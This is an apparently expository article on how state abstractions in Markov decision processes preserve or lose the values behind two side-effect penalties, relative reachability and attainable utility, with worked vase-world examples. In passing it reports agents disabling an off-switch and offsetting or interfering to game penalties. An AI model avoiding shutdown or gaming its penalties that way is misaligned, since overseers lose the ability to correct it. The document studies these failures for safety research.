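# Which state abstractions of a Markov decision process preserve reachability and auxiliary optimal values

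## What is a state abstraction, and what do the two side-effect scores compute?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose response depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The main practical difficulty is the number of states, which multiplies with every object because each state describes the whole situation. A robot that handles ten objects, each with ten possible positions, faces ten billion arrangements. A state abstraction is a function that merges some of these states, so that a computer can plan over a smaller set or check an agent's behaviour against it.

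Merging states removes distinctions between them, and which distinctions matter depends on what one wants to compute. The classical theory of state abstraction concerns whether an agent with a single reward can still find the best way to do its task after the merge. Side effects are the unintended changes that an agent makes to its environment while it pursues a task. Two scores measure them by how an action changes what the agent could do afterwards. Relative reachability measures the loss of access to other states, and the attainable-utility penalty measures the change in how well the agent could do on other tasks. Each score combines many optimal value functions, one for every state or every other task, and a merge that is harmless for the agent's own task may distort any of them.

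### Markov decision processes and a vase

An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. V\*(s) is the best discounted return that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q\*(s,a) is the best return after a given first action a. The two determine each other:

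Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) V\*(s')

V\*(s) = max_a Q\*(s,a)

A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Both side-effect scores also need a no-op, the action of doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In their opening example, an agent has to get from point A to point B quickly, and a vase is on the shortest path. A six-state version can be solved by hand. In it, the agent is at A, at B or at a detour point D, and the vase is intact or broken.

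| Position | "through" | "around" | no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to B, and the vase breaks | to D | stays at A |
| D | to B | to B | stays at D |
| B | to A | to A | stays at B |

Only taking "through" from A affects the vase, and nothing repairs it. The task gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in B, with γ = 0.9. An agent in B does best to stay there, so V\* is 10 in B and 9 in D, which is one step away. From A, Q\* is 9 for "through" and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for "around". An agent that maximizes only the task reward therefore breaks the vase, for a gain of 0.9. None of these task values depends on the condition of the vase.

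### Merging states into blocks

A state abstraction φ maps each state of the original MDP, called a ground state, to an abstract state. The ground states that map to the same abstract state form a block. Abstraction A is finer than abstraction B, and B is coarser than A, if B merges every pair of states that A merges. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) adapts this ordering from earlier work. The finest abstraction merges nothing, and the coarsest puts all states into one block. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists five classes of abstraction between these extremes, according to whether a merge preserves the one-step model, some set of values or only the best action.

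The function φ fixes which states belong together but not how a block behaves when its members behave differently. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, settle this with weights. Every ground state s receives a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, and the weights within each block add up to 1. The averaged model is the abstract MDP whose rewards and transitions are the weighted averages. For blocks b and b' and an action a:

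r_φ(b,a) = Σ_{s in b} w(s) r(s,a)

p_φ(b'|b,a) = Σ_{s in b} w(s) Σ_{s' in b'} p(s'|s,a)

Abel and colleagues put no further restriction on the weights, so one abstraction usually allows many averaged models. Vereecken and colleagues illustrate the effect of averaging with a five-state example. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with reward 0, and from 2b to state 4 with reward 1. If 2a and 2b are merged, the outcome of action a in the merged state depends on how the agent got there, so the process over blocks is no longer Markov. An averaged model is Markov by construction. With equal weights, action a in the merged state leads to state 3 or state 4 with probability one half each and gives a reward of one half, although these transitions are deterministic in the ground process.

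The optimal values of the averaged model are thus different objects from the optimal values of the ground MDP, and Abel and colleagues give them separate symbols. The same care applies to the side-effect scores, for which a merge can be exact in two senses:

- A score is *exact for lookup* if the true ground score takes one value per block, or one value per pair of blocks where it depends on two states. A table indexed by blocks can then store it without loss.
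- A score is *exact for planning* if solving the averaged model gives the true ground score.

Exactness for planning implies exactness for lookup, because the averaged model gives one value per block, and that value can be correct for every state in the block only if the states have the same true value. The converse is false, as an example with two states x and y shows. In both states, there are two actions, left and right, and either one ends the process. In x, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0; in y the rewards are swapped. V\* is 1 in both states, so one table entry is correct for both. But if the states are merged with equal weights, each action gives a reward of one half in the averaged model, so the optimal value there is one half.

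The two senses also differ in what they save. Lookup requires someone to have already computed the ground values or proved that they agree. It saves storage, and it saves time whenever a monitor later consults the table. Planning saves the computation of the ground values. Abel and colleagues make the related complaint that the criteria for exact abstraction often require solving the original problem, which defeats the purpose.

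### The baseline: what would have happened otherwise

Both scores compare the state that an action leads to with a baseline state. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere when the environment changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a diner eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Agents penalised relative to the starting state, on either measure, took the dish off the belt. Using the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted removes this interference but leads to offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be broken, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

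*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had chosen the no-op instead of its latest action, with all its earlier actions unchanged. Under this baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is zero, and the effect of an action is counted once, when the agent takes it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for both reasons. A comparison one step ahead can miss delayed effects, such as a vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt and that breaks two steps later. The usual remedy is to follow both states through a run of further no-ops.

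In the vase world, the no-op leaves the state unchanged, so the stepwise baseline is the state in which the agent acted. An agent that goes through the vase and then stays in B incurs one penalty. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would incur a penalty again at every later step.

### Relative reachability

The simplest way to penalise irreversible actions is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject this measure because it is insensitive to magnitude. Once the baseline is out of reach the penalty is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Their alternative looks at every state, and it starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

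R(x;y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r, at most 1, is a discount factor for reachability, which need not equal the γ of the task. If y is three steps away with certainty, R(x;y) = γ_r³; if no policy ever gets there, R(x;y) = 0. Reachability satisfies a recursion of the same kind as V\*:

R(x;y) = γ_r max_a Σ_z p(z|x,a) R(z;y) for x ≠ y

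R(y;y) = 1

The second line means that the agent gets 1 when it first reaches y, and leaving or returning later doesn't change that. R(·;y) is therefore the optimal value function of a slightly altered MDP in which reaching y ends the process with a reward of 1. An ordinary reward of 1 per step in y gives different values. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in B and stays there has a discounted return of 10, while the reachability of B from itself is 1.

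Setting γ_r = 1 removes the cost of time and leaves a plain question of possibility. Undiscounted reachability is the greatest probability, over all policies, of ever getting to y:

R(x;y) = max_π Prob(N < ∞)

Krakovna and colleagues prove that undiscounted reachability is the limit of discounted reachability as γ_r approaches 1. The core of the proof is that, for a fixed policy, E[γ_r^N] is the probability of ever arriving times the average of γ_r^N over the runs that do arrive, and that average tends to 1. At γ_r = 1, the recursion no longer has a unique solution when the agent can stay in place or cycle between states. For example, if the target is "A with the vase intact", any constant value on the three broken states satisfies the recursion. The correct value is the smallest non-negative one, 0.

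Relative reachability averages the losses over all states. For a current state s and a baseline state s' it is

d_RR(s;s') = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s';x) − R(s;x), 0)

The maximum with 0 discards gains, so new options cannot offset lost ones. A small example by the same authors shows this. Two vases give four states, depending on which are broken, and the agent can break either vase at any time. Suppose it breaks vase 1. If both vases are whole in the baseline, the agent has lost access to two of the four states (both whole, and only vase 2 broken), so the undiscounted score is 2/4. If only vase 2 is broken in the baseline, the agent has lost access to just that state, so the score is 1/4. The agent gets no credit for access to the state with only vase 1 broken, which is unreachable from this second baseline.

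Suppose the agent in the six-state world is at A with the vase intact. The no-op would leave it there, with all six states reachable. "Through" takes it to B and breaks the vase, after which it can reach only the three states where the vase is broken, so undiscounted relative reachability is 3/6 = 0.5. "Around" takes it to D with the vase intact, and it can still reach all six states, so the score is 0.

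Discounting changes both numbers, since it also counts delays. With γ_r = 0.9 the reachabilities are as follows.

| Target state | From A, intact (after the no-op) | From B, broken (after "through") | From D, intact (after "around") |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| D, intact | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B, intact | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| D, broken | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.590 |
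| B, broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729 |

"Through" loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 on the intact states. It brings the broken ones nearer, but the formula doesn't count that, so the score is 2.71/6 ≈ 0.45. "Around" now scores about 0.11 instead of 0, mostly because the agent needs two more steps from D to reach any state with a broken vase. This is a strange thing to penalise, and it happens because every state has the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weights that reflect which states people value.

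The measure requires a table of the reachability of every state from every state, which has |S|² entries, or 36 for six states. Its authors say that the exact form is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Merging the |S| states into m blocks would cut the table to m² entries, which would help a lot if those entries were still correct.

### The attainable-utility penalty

Turner and colleagues replace the target states with auxiliary rewards, which are rewards that the agent is not asked to maximise. The designer supplies a finite set of them. If Q_i is the optimal Q-function for the i-th auxiliary reward, the penalty for action a in state s is

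PENALTY(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)|

The stepwise inaction baseline is part of this definition, since each term sets an action against the no-op from the same state.

The penalty counts increases in each Q_i as much as decreases, even though a greater ability to pursue other goals seems harmless. Turner and colleagues penalise increases to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, after which it could earn no reward. Avoiding shutdown would then raise every Q_i relative to the no-op, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it. In their gridworld experiments, the agent penalised only for decreases did disable the off-switch.

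For the vase world, take a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact, again with γ = 0.9. After the no-op at A, the agent can keep the vase intact forever, so Q(A intact, no-op) = 10. "Through" yields 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards, so its Q-value is 1 and its penalty is |1 − 10| = 9. "Around" leaves the vase intact, so its Q-value is 10 and its penalty is 0.

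The size of such a number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a normaliser. One of their options is the total value of the no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s,no-op)

The agent then maximises r(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a)/SCALE(s), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At A with the vase intact, SCALE is 10, so the scaled penalty is 9/10 = 0.9 for "through" and still 0 for "around".

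This form of SCALE assumes strictly positive auxiliary rewards, but the vase reward is 0 once the vase has broken. The ratio in the broken states is then 0/0, which one can read as 0 because no action there changes any auxiliary value. Adding a constant to the reward would avoid the 0/0 but change the scaled score. Turner and colleagues prove that such a constant leaves the penalty unchanged, because it cancels in each difference, but it does not cancel in SCALE. With rewards of 1.1 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, the penalty for "through" is still 9, while the scaled score falls to 9/11 ≈ 0.82.

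Whether a penalty changes the agent's behavior depends on its weight. The detour lowers task value by 0.9. With the scaled attainable-utility penalty, "through" has value 9 − 0.9λ and "around" has 8.1, so the agent spares the vase only if λ exceeds 1. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, it would still walk through the vase. With undiscounted relative reachability and a weight β, "through" has value 9 − 0.5β, so β must exceed 1.8. An error in the score has the same effect as an error in λ or β, so a merge that shrinks the score can change which path the agent takes.

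The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, 30 by default, and report that five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects in their gridworlds. Learning a few Q-functions also takes much less computation than computing reachability between all pairs of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the attainable-utility penalty and keeps the comparison with inaction, but allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of Q-values and adjusts λ while the agent runs.

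### One family of measures

Krakovna and colleagues observe that both scores fit a single pattern, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s;s') = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(s') − V_x(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value, V_x(s) is the value of state s according to x, w_x is a weight and f summarises a difference d. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, with V_x(s) = R(s;x), w_x = 1/|S| and f(d) = max(d,0). For attainable utility, the sources are the auxiliary rewards, V_x is the optimal value function for reward x, w_x is one divided by the number of auxiliary rewards and f(d) = |d|. f can be chosen separately from the other terms, and Krakovna and colleagues also tested relative reachability with absolute differences and attainable utility with decreases only.

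Turner and colleagues' penalty has Q-values of actions where this formula has values of states, but the two agree up to a constant in a simple case. Suppose that each auxiliary reward r_i depends only on the current state and that transitions are deterministic. Let s_a and s_0 be the states that follow action a and the no-op. Then Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s) + γV_i(s_a) and Q_i(s,no-op) = r_i(s) + γV_i(s_0). The immediate reward cancels, which leaves

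PENALTY(s,a) = γ Σ_i |V_i(s_0) − V_i(s_a)|

This is a value-difference measure with w_x = γ. It matches the result in the vase world, where the auxiliary value is 10 at A with the vase intact and 0 at B with the vase broken, and 0.9 × 10 = 9. If transitions are random, each V_i becomes an expectation over next states. If the reward depends on the action, the sum also includes the difference in immediate reward.

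Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of their approach, with one auxiliary reward per state that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues add that this holds only if the agent cannot reach the state again later in the same episode. Otherwise the agent collects the reward on every visit, whereas reachability counts the state only once. Turner and colleagues capped the Q-values of these indicator rewards at 1 in their experiments to imitate reachability.

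Because both scores share this form, a merge that preserves every V_x in the sum also preserves the score, whatever the weights and f. The converse is false because f discards information. For example, relative reachability can still be correct after a merge changes some reachabilities, provided the errors fall on states to which the agent has gained access.

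## What does each class of abstraction guarantee for a single reward?

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines the five classes of abstraction mentioned earlier. Each class sets a condition that states in the same block must meet. A looser condition allows larger blocks but guarantees less once the states are merged.

For side-effect scores, it also matters whether planning in the averaged model returns the right values or only the right actions.

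### Five conditions

David Abel writes the conditions as formulas in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In these formulas, P(s,a,b) is the total probability that action a takes the agent from state s into block b, and Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in s and following policy π afterwards.

| Class | Condition on any two states s1 and s2 in the same block |
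|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | r(s1,a) = r(s2,a) and P(s1,a,b) = P(s2,a,b) for every action a and block b |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Q^π(s1,a) = Q^π(s2,a) for every action a and policy π |
| Q\*-irrelevance | Q\*(s1,a) = Q\*(s2,a) for every action a |
| a\*-irrelevance | V\*(s1) = V\*(s2), and some action is optimal in the whole block |
| π\*-irrelevance | Some action is optimal in the whole block |

Model-irrelevance is also called bisimulation, for which Walsh and colleagues cite *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Dean and Greig, 2003). *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) introduced π\*-irrelevance as "policy irrelevance". Its definition requires only that some optimal policy choose the same action in all the merged states, which settles how to handle ties between optimal actions.

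Abel's example of a harmless merge is a wide hallway with an exit across its far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect its distance from the exit, so all the cells in a row can share a block. For a hallway N cells wide and M cells long, this reduces the number of states from N × M to M. The merge satisfies model-irrelevance and the other four conditions.

### Why the classes form an order

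Li and colleagues prove that every abstraction in one class also belongs to every class below it in the table.

To get from model-irrelevance to Qπ-irrelevance, take a policy π that chooses the same action throughout each block, and count returns over a limited number of steps. Over zero steps, every return is 0. Suppose that the returns over n steps take one value per block, and write V_n(b) for the value of following π from block b. The return over n + 1 steps is then

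Q_{n+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_b P(s,a,b) V_n(b)

Under model-irrelevance, every term on the right-hand side is the same for all states in a block, so the returns over n + 1 steps are too. These returns approach Q^π as n grows.

The order holds only if Qπ-irrelevance is restricted to policies that choose actions the same way in every state of a block, although Abel's formula quantifies over all policies. Suppose two identical corridors lead to two identical rooms, each with a prize. Merging the corridors with each other, and the rooms with each other, satisfies model-irrelevance. But a policy that takes the prize in only one of the rooms gives the two corridors different returns, so the merge violates Qπ-irrelevance for that policy.

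Qπ-irrelevance for such policies is enough to imply Q\*-irrelevance. Policy iteration computes Q^π for the current policy, switches every state to the action with the highest Q^π, and repeats. In a finite MDP, it ends with an optimal policy. If it starts with a policy that treats each block uniformly, Qπ-irrelevance ensures that the states in a block have the same Q-values, so the improved policy can again choose one action per block. The final policy is therefore also uniform within blocks, and its Q-values, which are Q\*, agree within each block.

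Two states with the same Q\* for every action also have the same maximum and the same maximising actions, so Q\*-irrelevance implies a\*-irrelevance. This in turn implies π\*-irrelevance, which requires a shared optimal action but not equal V\*.

None of these steps works in reverse:

- Let γ = 0.9, and compare a state that pays 0.9 and ends the process with a state that pays nothing and leads to a payment of 1 on the next step. Every policy gets a return of 0.9 from both, so merging them satisfies Qπ-irrelevance, but their rewards and transitions differ.
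- If one corridor leads to a room where the agent may take a prize and another to a room where it receives the same prize automatically, the corridors have equal Q\*. A policy that leaves the optional prize gets different returns from them.
- Two states can share their best action and its value while the second-best action is worth more in one of them. They satisfy a\*-irrelevance but not Q\*-irrelevance.
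- Jong and Stone tested their method on a 500-state taxi problem in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Until the pickup, the best move does not depend on the destination, so states that differ only in the destination satisfy π\*-irrelevance. Their values differ, because a longer trip costs more.

Splitting blocks preserves Q\*-, a\*- and π\*-irrelevance, since fewer pairs of states then have to meet the condition. It can break model-irrelevance, because that condition depends on which blocks the transitions lead to. Suppose only one row of the hallway forms a block and every other cell is a block of its own. Moving forward now takes the merged cells into different blocks, which violates model-irrelevance even though those cells still have the same Q\* values.

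### What planning and learning return

An agent can use an abstraction to plan in the averaged model or to learn from experience without a model. The standard method for learning without a model is Q-learning. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the current block and action towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next block. Walsh and colleagues list what the 2006 paper proves about each use. In the table, the greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

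| Class | Policy from planning in the averaged model | Q-learning over blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model-, Qπ- and Q\*-irrelevance | Optimal in the ground MDP | Converges, and the greedy policy is optimal |
| a\*-irrelevance | Optimal in the ground MDP | May fail to converge, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| π\*-irrelevance | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to estimates whose greedy policy is suboptimal |

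The planning results are about policies, but a stronger result holds under Q\*-irrelevance. Planning in the averaged model returns the ground Q\* itself, whatever the weights, so Q\* is exact for planning in the sense introduced earlier.

To prove this, write q(b,a) for the value of Q\*(s,a) that all states s in block b share, and v(b) = max_a q(b,a) for their common V\*. For each state s in b, the ground equation for Q\* is

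q(b,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) V\*(s')

Since V\* is the same throughout each block, the next states can be grouped by block:

q(b,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_b' P(s,a,b') v(b')

Now multiply both sides by the weight w(s) and add up over all s in b. The left side remains q(b,a), because the weights add up to 1. On the right, the weighted rewards add up to r_φ(b,a) and the weighted probabilities to p_φ(b'|b,a), by the definition of the averaged model. The result is

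q(b,a) = r_φ(b,a) + γ Σ_b' p_φ(b'|b,a) max_a' q(b',a')

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values of the averaged model. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so those Q-values are q, which completes the proof. Abel and colleagues bound the error when the Q\* values of merged states differ by up to ε, and the exact result is the case ε = 0.

The proof requires the states in a block to agree only on the sum of reward and discounted future value, so their rewards and transitions can differ. Suppose a hallway is three cells wide, and the three cells of one row are merged with equal weights. In the averaged model, moving forward leads to each cell of the next row with probability one third, while in the ground MDP the agent always reaches the cell straight ahead. The averaged transition is wrong for every cell in the merged row, but the computed values are right because the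 three cells it might lead to have the same V\*.

### Equal values without equal Q-values

If merged states agree only on V\*, most of the calculation still works. The states may now have different Q\*(s,a), so the left side becomes a weighted average:

Σ_{s in b} w(s) Q\*(s,a) = r_φ(b,a) + γ Σ_b' p_φ(b'|b,a) v(b')

The right side is the value of action a in the averaged model if v gives the correct values for the next blocks. v solves the averaged model only if the highest of these averages over all actions equals v(b). No average can exceed v(b), because no Q\*(s,a) exceeds V\*(s).

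Under a\*-irrelevance, a single action has value v(b) in every state of the block, so its average value over the block is also v(b). Planning therefore returns the ground V\*.

The converse also holds if every state has a positive weight, so a\*-irrelevance is then both necessary and sufficient for planning to return V\*. When planning returns V\* for every state, V\* must be the same throughout each block, and some action must have an average of exactly v(b). No term in that average is above v(b), so none can be below it, and the action is optimal in every state of the block. The result fits the remark by Walsh and colleagues that, among the classes they compare, a\* gives the smallest abstract models that still guarantee optimal planning.

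The values of the other actions may not be preserved. Suppose that "left" gives a reward of 1 in both of two merged states, while "right" gives 0 in one and 0.6 in the other, and every action ends the process. With equal weights, the averaged model gives the correct value of 1 for "left" but 0.3 for "right", which is wrong in both states. An agent using this model still chooses the best action, but a score that uses the Q-value of a suboptimal action, possibly the no-op, will be wrong.

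The states x and y described earlier show why V\* alone is not enough. Both are worth 1, but their best actions differ. If x has weight w, the block's value in the averaged model is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is below 1 for any positive weights, not just equal ones. No policy over blocks can collect 1 in both states, so merging them loses reward as well as accuracy.

The error spreads to earlier decisions. Suppose in a third state, the agent can either take a reward of 0.8 and stop or move to x without a reward. At γ = 0.9, moving is worth 0.9. In the averaged model with equal weights, moving is worth 0.45, so a planner takes the 0.8.

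### How π\*-irrelevance goes wrong

Jong and Stone give a four-state example in which a planner fails even though merging states preserves an optimal policy. Two variables, X and Y, describe the states. The two actions are called solid and dashed here, after the arrows in their diagram, and rewards are not discounted. The agent starts with X = 0. The solid action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with X = 1 in which either action gives 3. The dashed action gives 1 and leads to the other state with X = 1, in which solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. The episode ends after this second action. At the start, solid therefore has value 3 and dashed has value 2.

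One optimal policy chooses solid when X = 0 and dashed when X = 1. It ignores Y, so π\*-irrelevance allows merging the states that differ only in Y. After the merge, both starting actions lead to the same block, but dashed gives 1 more reward on the way. With equal weights, dashed has a value of 3 and solid a value of 2 in the averaged model, although solid is actually better. Other weights change both values but leave dashed ahead by 1, so a planner always makes the wrong choice.

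This explains an apparent conflict in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, where Abel lists a value loss of zero for π\*-irrelevance but repeats the theorem that such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. He defines value loss by the best policy that can be expressed using the blocks. In this example that policy is optimal, but a planner that uses the averaged model doesn't find it. To avoid this problem, Jong and Stone apply the merge only inside options, which are actions that last for several steps, so that the agent can learn to avoid an option if its merge does harm.

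### Learning from experience

In Q-learning, the agent's experience determines the weights implicitly. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) defines w(s) as the probability that the underlying state is s, given the abstract state that the agent observes. It restates the theorem that, under Q\*-irrelevance, Q-learning over blocks converges to the optimal Q-values of the ground MDP, with the usual conditions that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step sizes of its updates decay appropriately.

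Under a\*-irrelevance, the weights affect the estimates for suboptimal actions. In the example where "right" gives a reward of 0 or 0.6, the estimate for "right" depends on how often the agent has recently tried it in each of the two states. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns can keep shifting that proportion, so the estimate may not converge. Walsh and colleagues note that Q-learning converges if the agent's behaviour stays fixed. Whether or not the behaviour changes, the estimate for "left" tends to 1, and "left" is the greedy action.

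### The Color and Counter grid

Walsh and colleagues compare three of the classes in a grid world whose states have four variables: the coordinates X and Y, and a Color and a Counter that each take d values. At any location, the agent can raise the Counter by one step at a cost of 1, or the Color by one step at a cost of 1 plus its current value. Both variables return to 0 after their highest value. For each class, they determine which variables an abstraction has to keep.

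| Class | Variables kept | Growth of the state space with d |
|---|---|---|
| No abstraction | Color, Counter, Y, X | d² |
| Q\*-irrelevance | Color, Y, X | d |
| a\*-irrelevance | Y, X | constant |
| π\*-irrelevance | X | constant |

The differences follow from the costs. V\* depends only on the agent's position, so the two extra actions have the values

Q\*(s,CounterUp) = −1 + γ V\*(position)

Q\*(s,ColorUp) = −Color − 1 + γ V\*(position)

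The Counter appears in neither expression, so Q\*-irrelevance can drop it, but the Color appears in the second and has to stay. a\*-irrelevance can drop the Color too, because raising the Color is never the best action and its exact value need not be preserved. With d = 10, each location corresponds to 100 ground states, which Q\*-irrelevance reduces to ten and a\*-irrelevance to one.

The best action also happens to depend only on X, so π\*-irrelevance drops Y as well. This gives the smallest abstraction, but when Walsh and colleagues plan with it in other instances of the grid, they get a suboptimal policy. The abstractions from Q\*- and a\*-irrelevance still give optimal policies.

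### The price of finding a merge

Walsh and colleagues call the discovery times "admittedly daunting" because checking Q\*- or a\*-irrelevance requires the optimal values of the ground MDP. They justify the time by reusing the abstraction in related MDPs. Estimated values are a poor substitute for the optimal ones. In one of Jong and Stone's runs of Q-learning on the four-state example, the estimates for two equally good actions were 3.00 and 2.60 after 50 episodes. Comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that Y matters, so Jong and Stone ran 25 independent trials and used a statistical test.

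The coarsest model-irrelevance abstraction can be found without solving the MDP. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) calls a partition of the states homogeneous if, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. Its algorithm finds the coarsest homogeneous refinement of any starting partition. If the starting partition groups states that have equal rewards for every action, then repeatedly splitting blocks whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other block, until none remain, gives the coarsest abstraction that satisfies model-irrelevance. Dean and Givan designed the algorithm to work on compact descriptions of an MDP, without listing every state.

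### Every condition refers to one reward

Even this method starts from a particular reward, as does every definition in the family. Model-irrelevance compares r(s,a), and the other conditions compare returns or best actions under the same r. Changing the reward can therefore invalidate a merge, even if the transition dynamics stay the same.

Suppose the reward in the hallway is for reaching a single cell halfway along the middle column, instead of the exit. In that cell's row, an agent on the left has to go right and an agent on the right has to go left. No single action is optimal across the whole row, so merging the row violates π\*-irrelevance and therefore all five conditions. The transitions between rows are the same as before.

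A new purpose can also require new conditions when the reward stays the same. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) notes that Li and colleagues analysed their five conditions for learning an optimal policy. It introduces separate irrelevance conditions for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy collected.

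## Why does an abstraction built for one reward miss side effects?

In the vase world, the condition of the vase affects neither the agent's movements nor its task reward. Even model-irrelevance, the strictest of the five classes, therefore allows an abstraction to merge each intact-vase state with the corresponding broken-vase state. The merge does not affect task performance, but neither side-effect score then reflects the broken vase.

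### The vase world reduced to positions

Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm builds this abstraction from the task reward alone. It starts by grouping states with equal rewards, so the two states at B form one block and the four states at A and D form another. The action "around" leads from A to D but from D to B, so the algorithm separates the states at A from those at D. Both states in each block now move to the same block under every action, so the algorithm stops with three blocks, one for each position.

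Movement and task reward are the same for both states in a block, so the averaged model has the correct transitions, rewards and task values for any choice of weights.

Relative reachability now has three target states instead of six. The agent can walk from any position to any other, so every undiscounted reachability is 1 and no action reduces it. The attainable-utility penalty uses the same auxiliary reward as before, which is 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact. In the averaged model, the reward in each block is the weight of the state where the vase is intact. With equal weights, this is 0.5 everywhere, so the agent's return is 0.5 × 10 = 5 whatever it does, and the penalty for any action is |5 − 5| = 0.

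| At A with the vase intact | Six ground states | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Task value of "through" | 9 | 9 |
| Task value of "around" | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Undiscounted relative reachability, "through" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Undiscounted relative reachability, "around" | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable-utility penalty, "through" | 9 | 0 |
| Attainable-utility penalty, "around" | 0 | 0 |

The abstraction also changes the agent's decision. The agent takes the detour under the ground scores once β exceeds 1.8, but it always breaks the vase under the abstract scores, because "through" scores 9 and "around" scores 8.1 for every β. The same happens with the scaled attainable-utility penalty, for which the ground threshold was λ = 1.

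Discounted reachability gives positive scores in the abstract model, but they don't favor the detour through D. At γ_r = 0.9, moving from A to B makes A and D slightly more distant, for a score of (0.1 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.063. Moving from A to D also scores 0.063, and continuing from D to B adds another 0.063. The detour is therefore worse than the direct path in both reward and side-effect score. Raising β above about 142 makes the agent stay at A, but no value of β makes it take the detour.

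A looser class, a\*-irrelevance, would also allow A and D to share a block, because both are worth 9 and "through" is optimal in both. The detour point would then no longer be a separate state.

### A score computed from blocks cannot register a merged change

The failure doesn't depend on the details of the vase world. Suppose a score depends on the current state s and the baseline s' only through their blocks, so that it has the form D(φ(s); φ(s')). If φ merges s1 and s2, then for every baseline

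D(φ(s1); φ(s')) = D(φ(s2); φ(s'))

The score is the same whether the agent ends up in s1 or s2. If the baseline is itself in the same block b as the current state, a value-difference measure gives

Σ_x w_x f(V_x(b) − V_x(b)) = Σ_x w_x f(0) = 0

since f(0) = 0 for both absolute differences and losses. So if φ merges the states before and after a change, any such score computed from φ reports no change.

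"Through" moves the agent from A to B as well as breaking the vase, so its side effect is the difference between B with the vase broken and B with the vase intact. The abstraction puts these two states in the same block, so "through" gets the same score as a harmless walk from A to B. A monitor that records all past blocks also fails to detect the damage, because the harmless walk produces the same record.

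This rules out several repairs that might seem promising:

- A larger penalty weight multiplies the same wrong score.
- A different baseline still has to pass through φ. The starting state, the state after complete inaction and the stepwise baseline are all in block A when the agent first acts, and φ has already removed the condition of the vase from each of them.
- Following both states through further no-ops doesn't reveal delayed damage. Krakovna and colleagues do this by replacing V_x(s) with a weighted average of V_x along the run, where the state after k no-ops has weight (1 − γ)γ^k. Under model-irrelevance, merged states have the same probabilities of being in each block after any number of no-ops, so these averages are equal too.
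- Better planning has nothing to correct. The abstract model already gives the exact task values, and a perfect planner would choose "through" with full confidence in its result.

Changing the weights inside the blocks can make the attainable-utility penalty positive, but the penalty still doesn't depend on whether the agent breaks the vase. Suppose the intact state has weight 0.8 at A and D and 0.2 at B, as it might if the weights came from records of an agent that usually broke the vase on its way. The averaged auxiliary reward is then lower at B than elsewhere, so "through" has a penalty of 0.54. The true penalty for "through" is 9 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is already broken. The agent would also receive the 0.54 penalty on the detour, when it moves from D to B.

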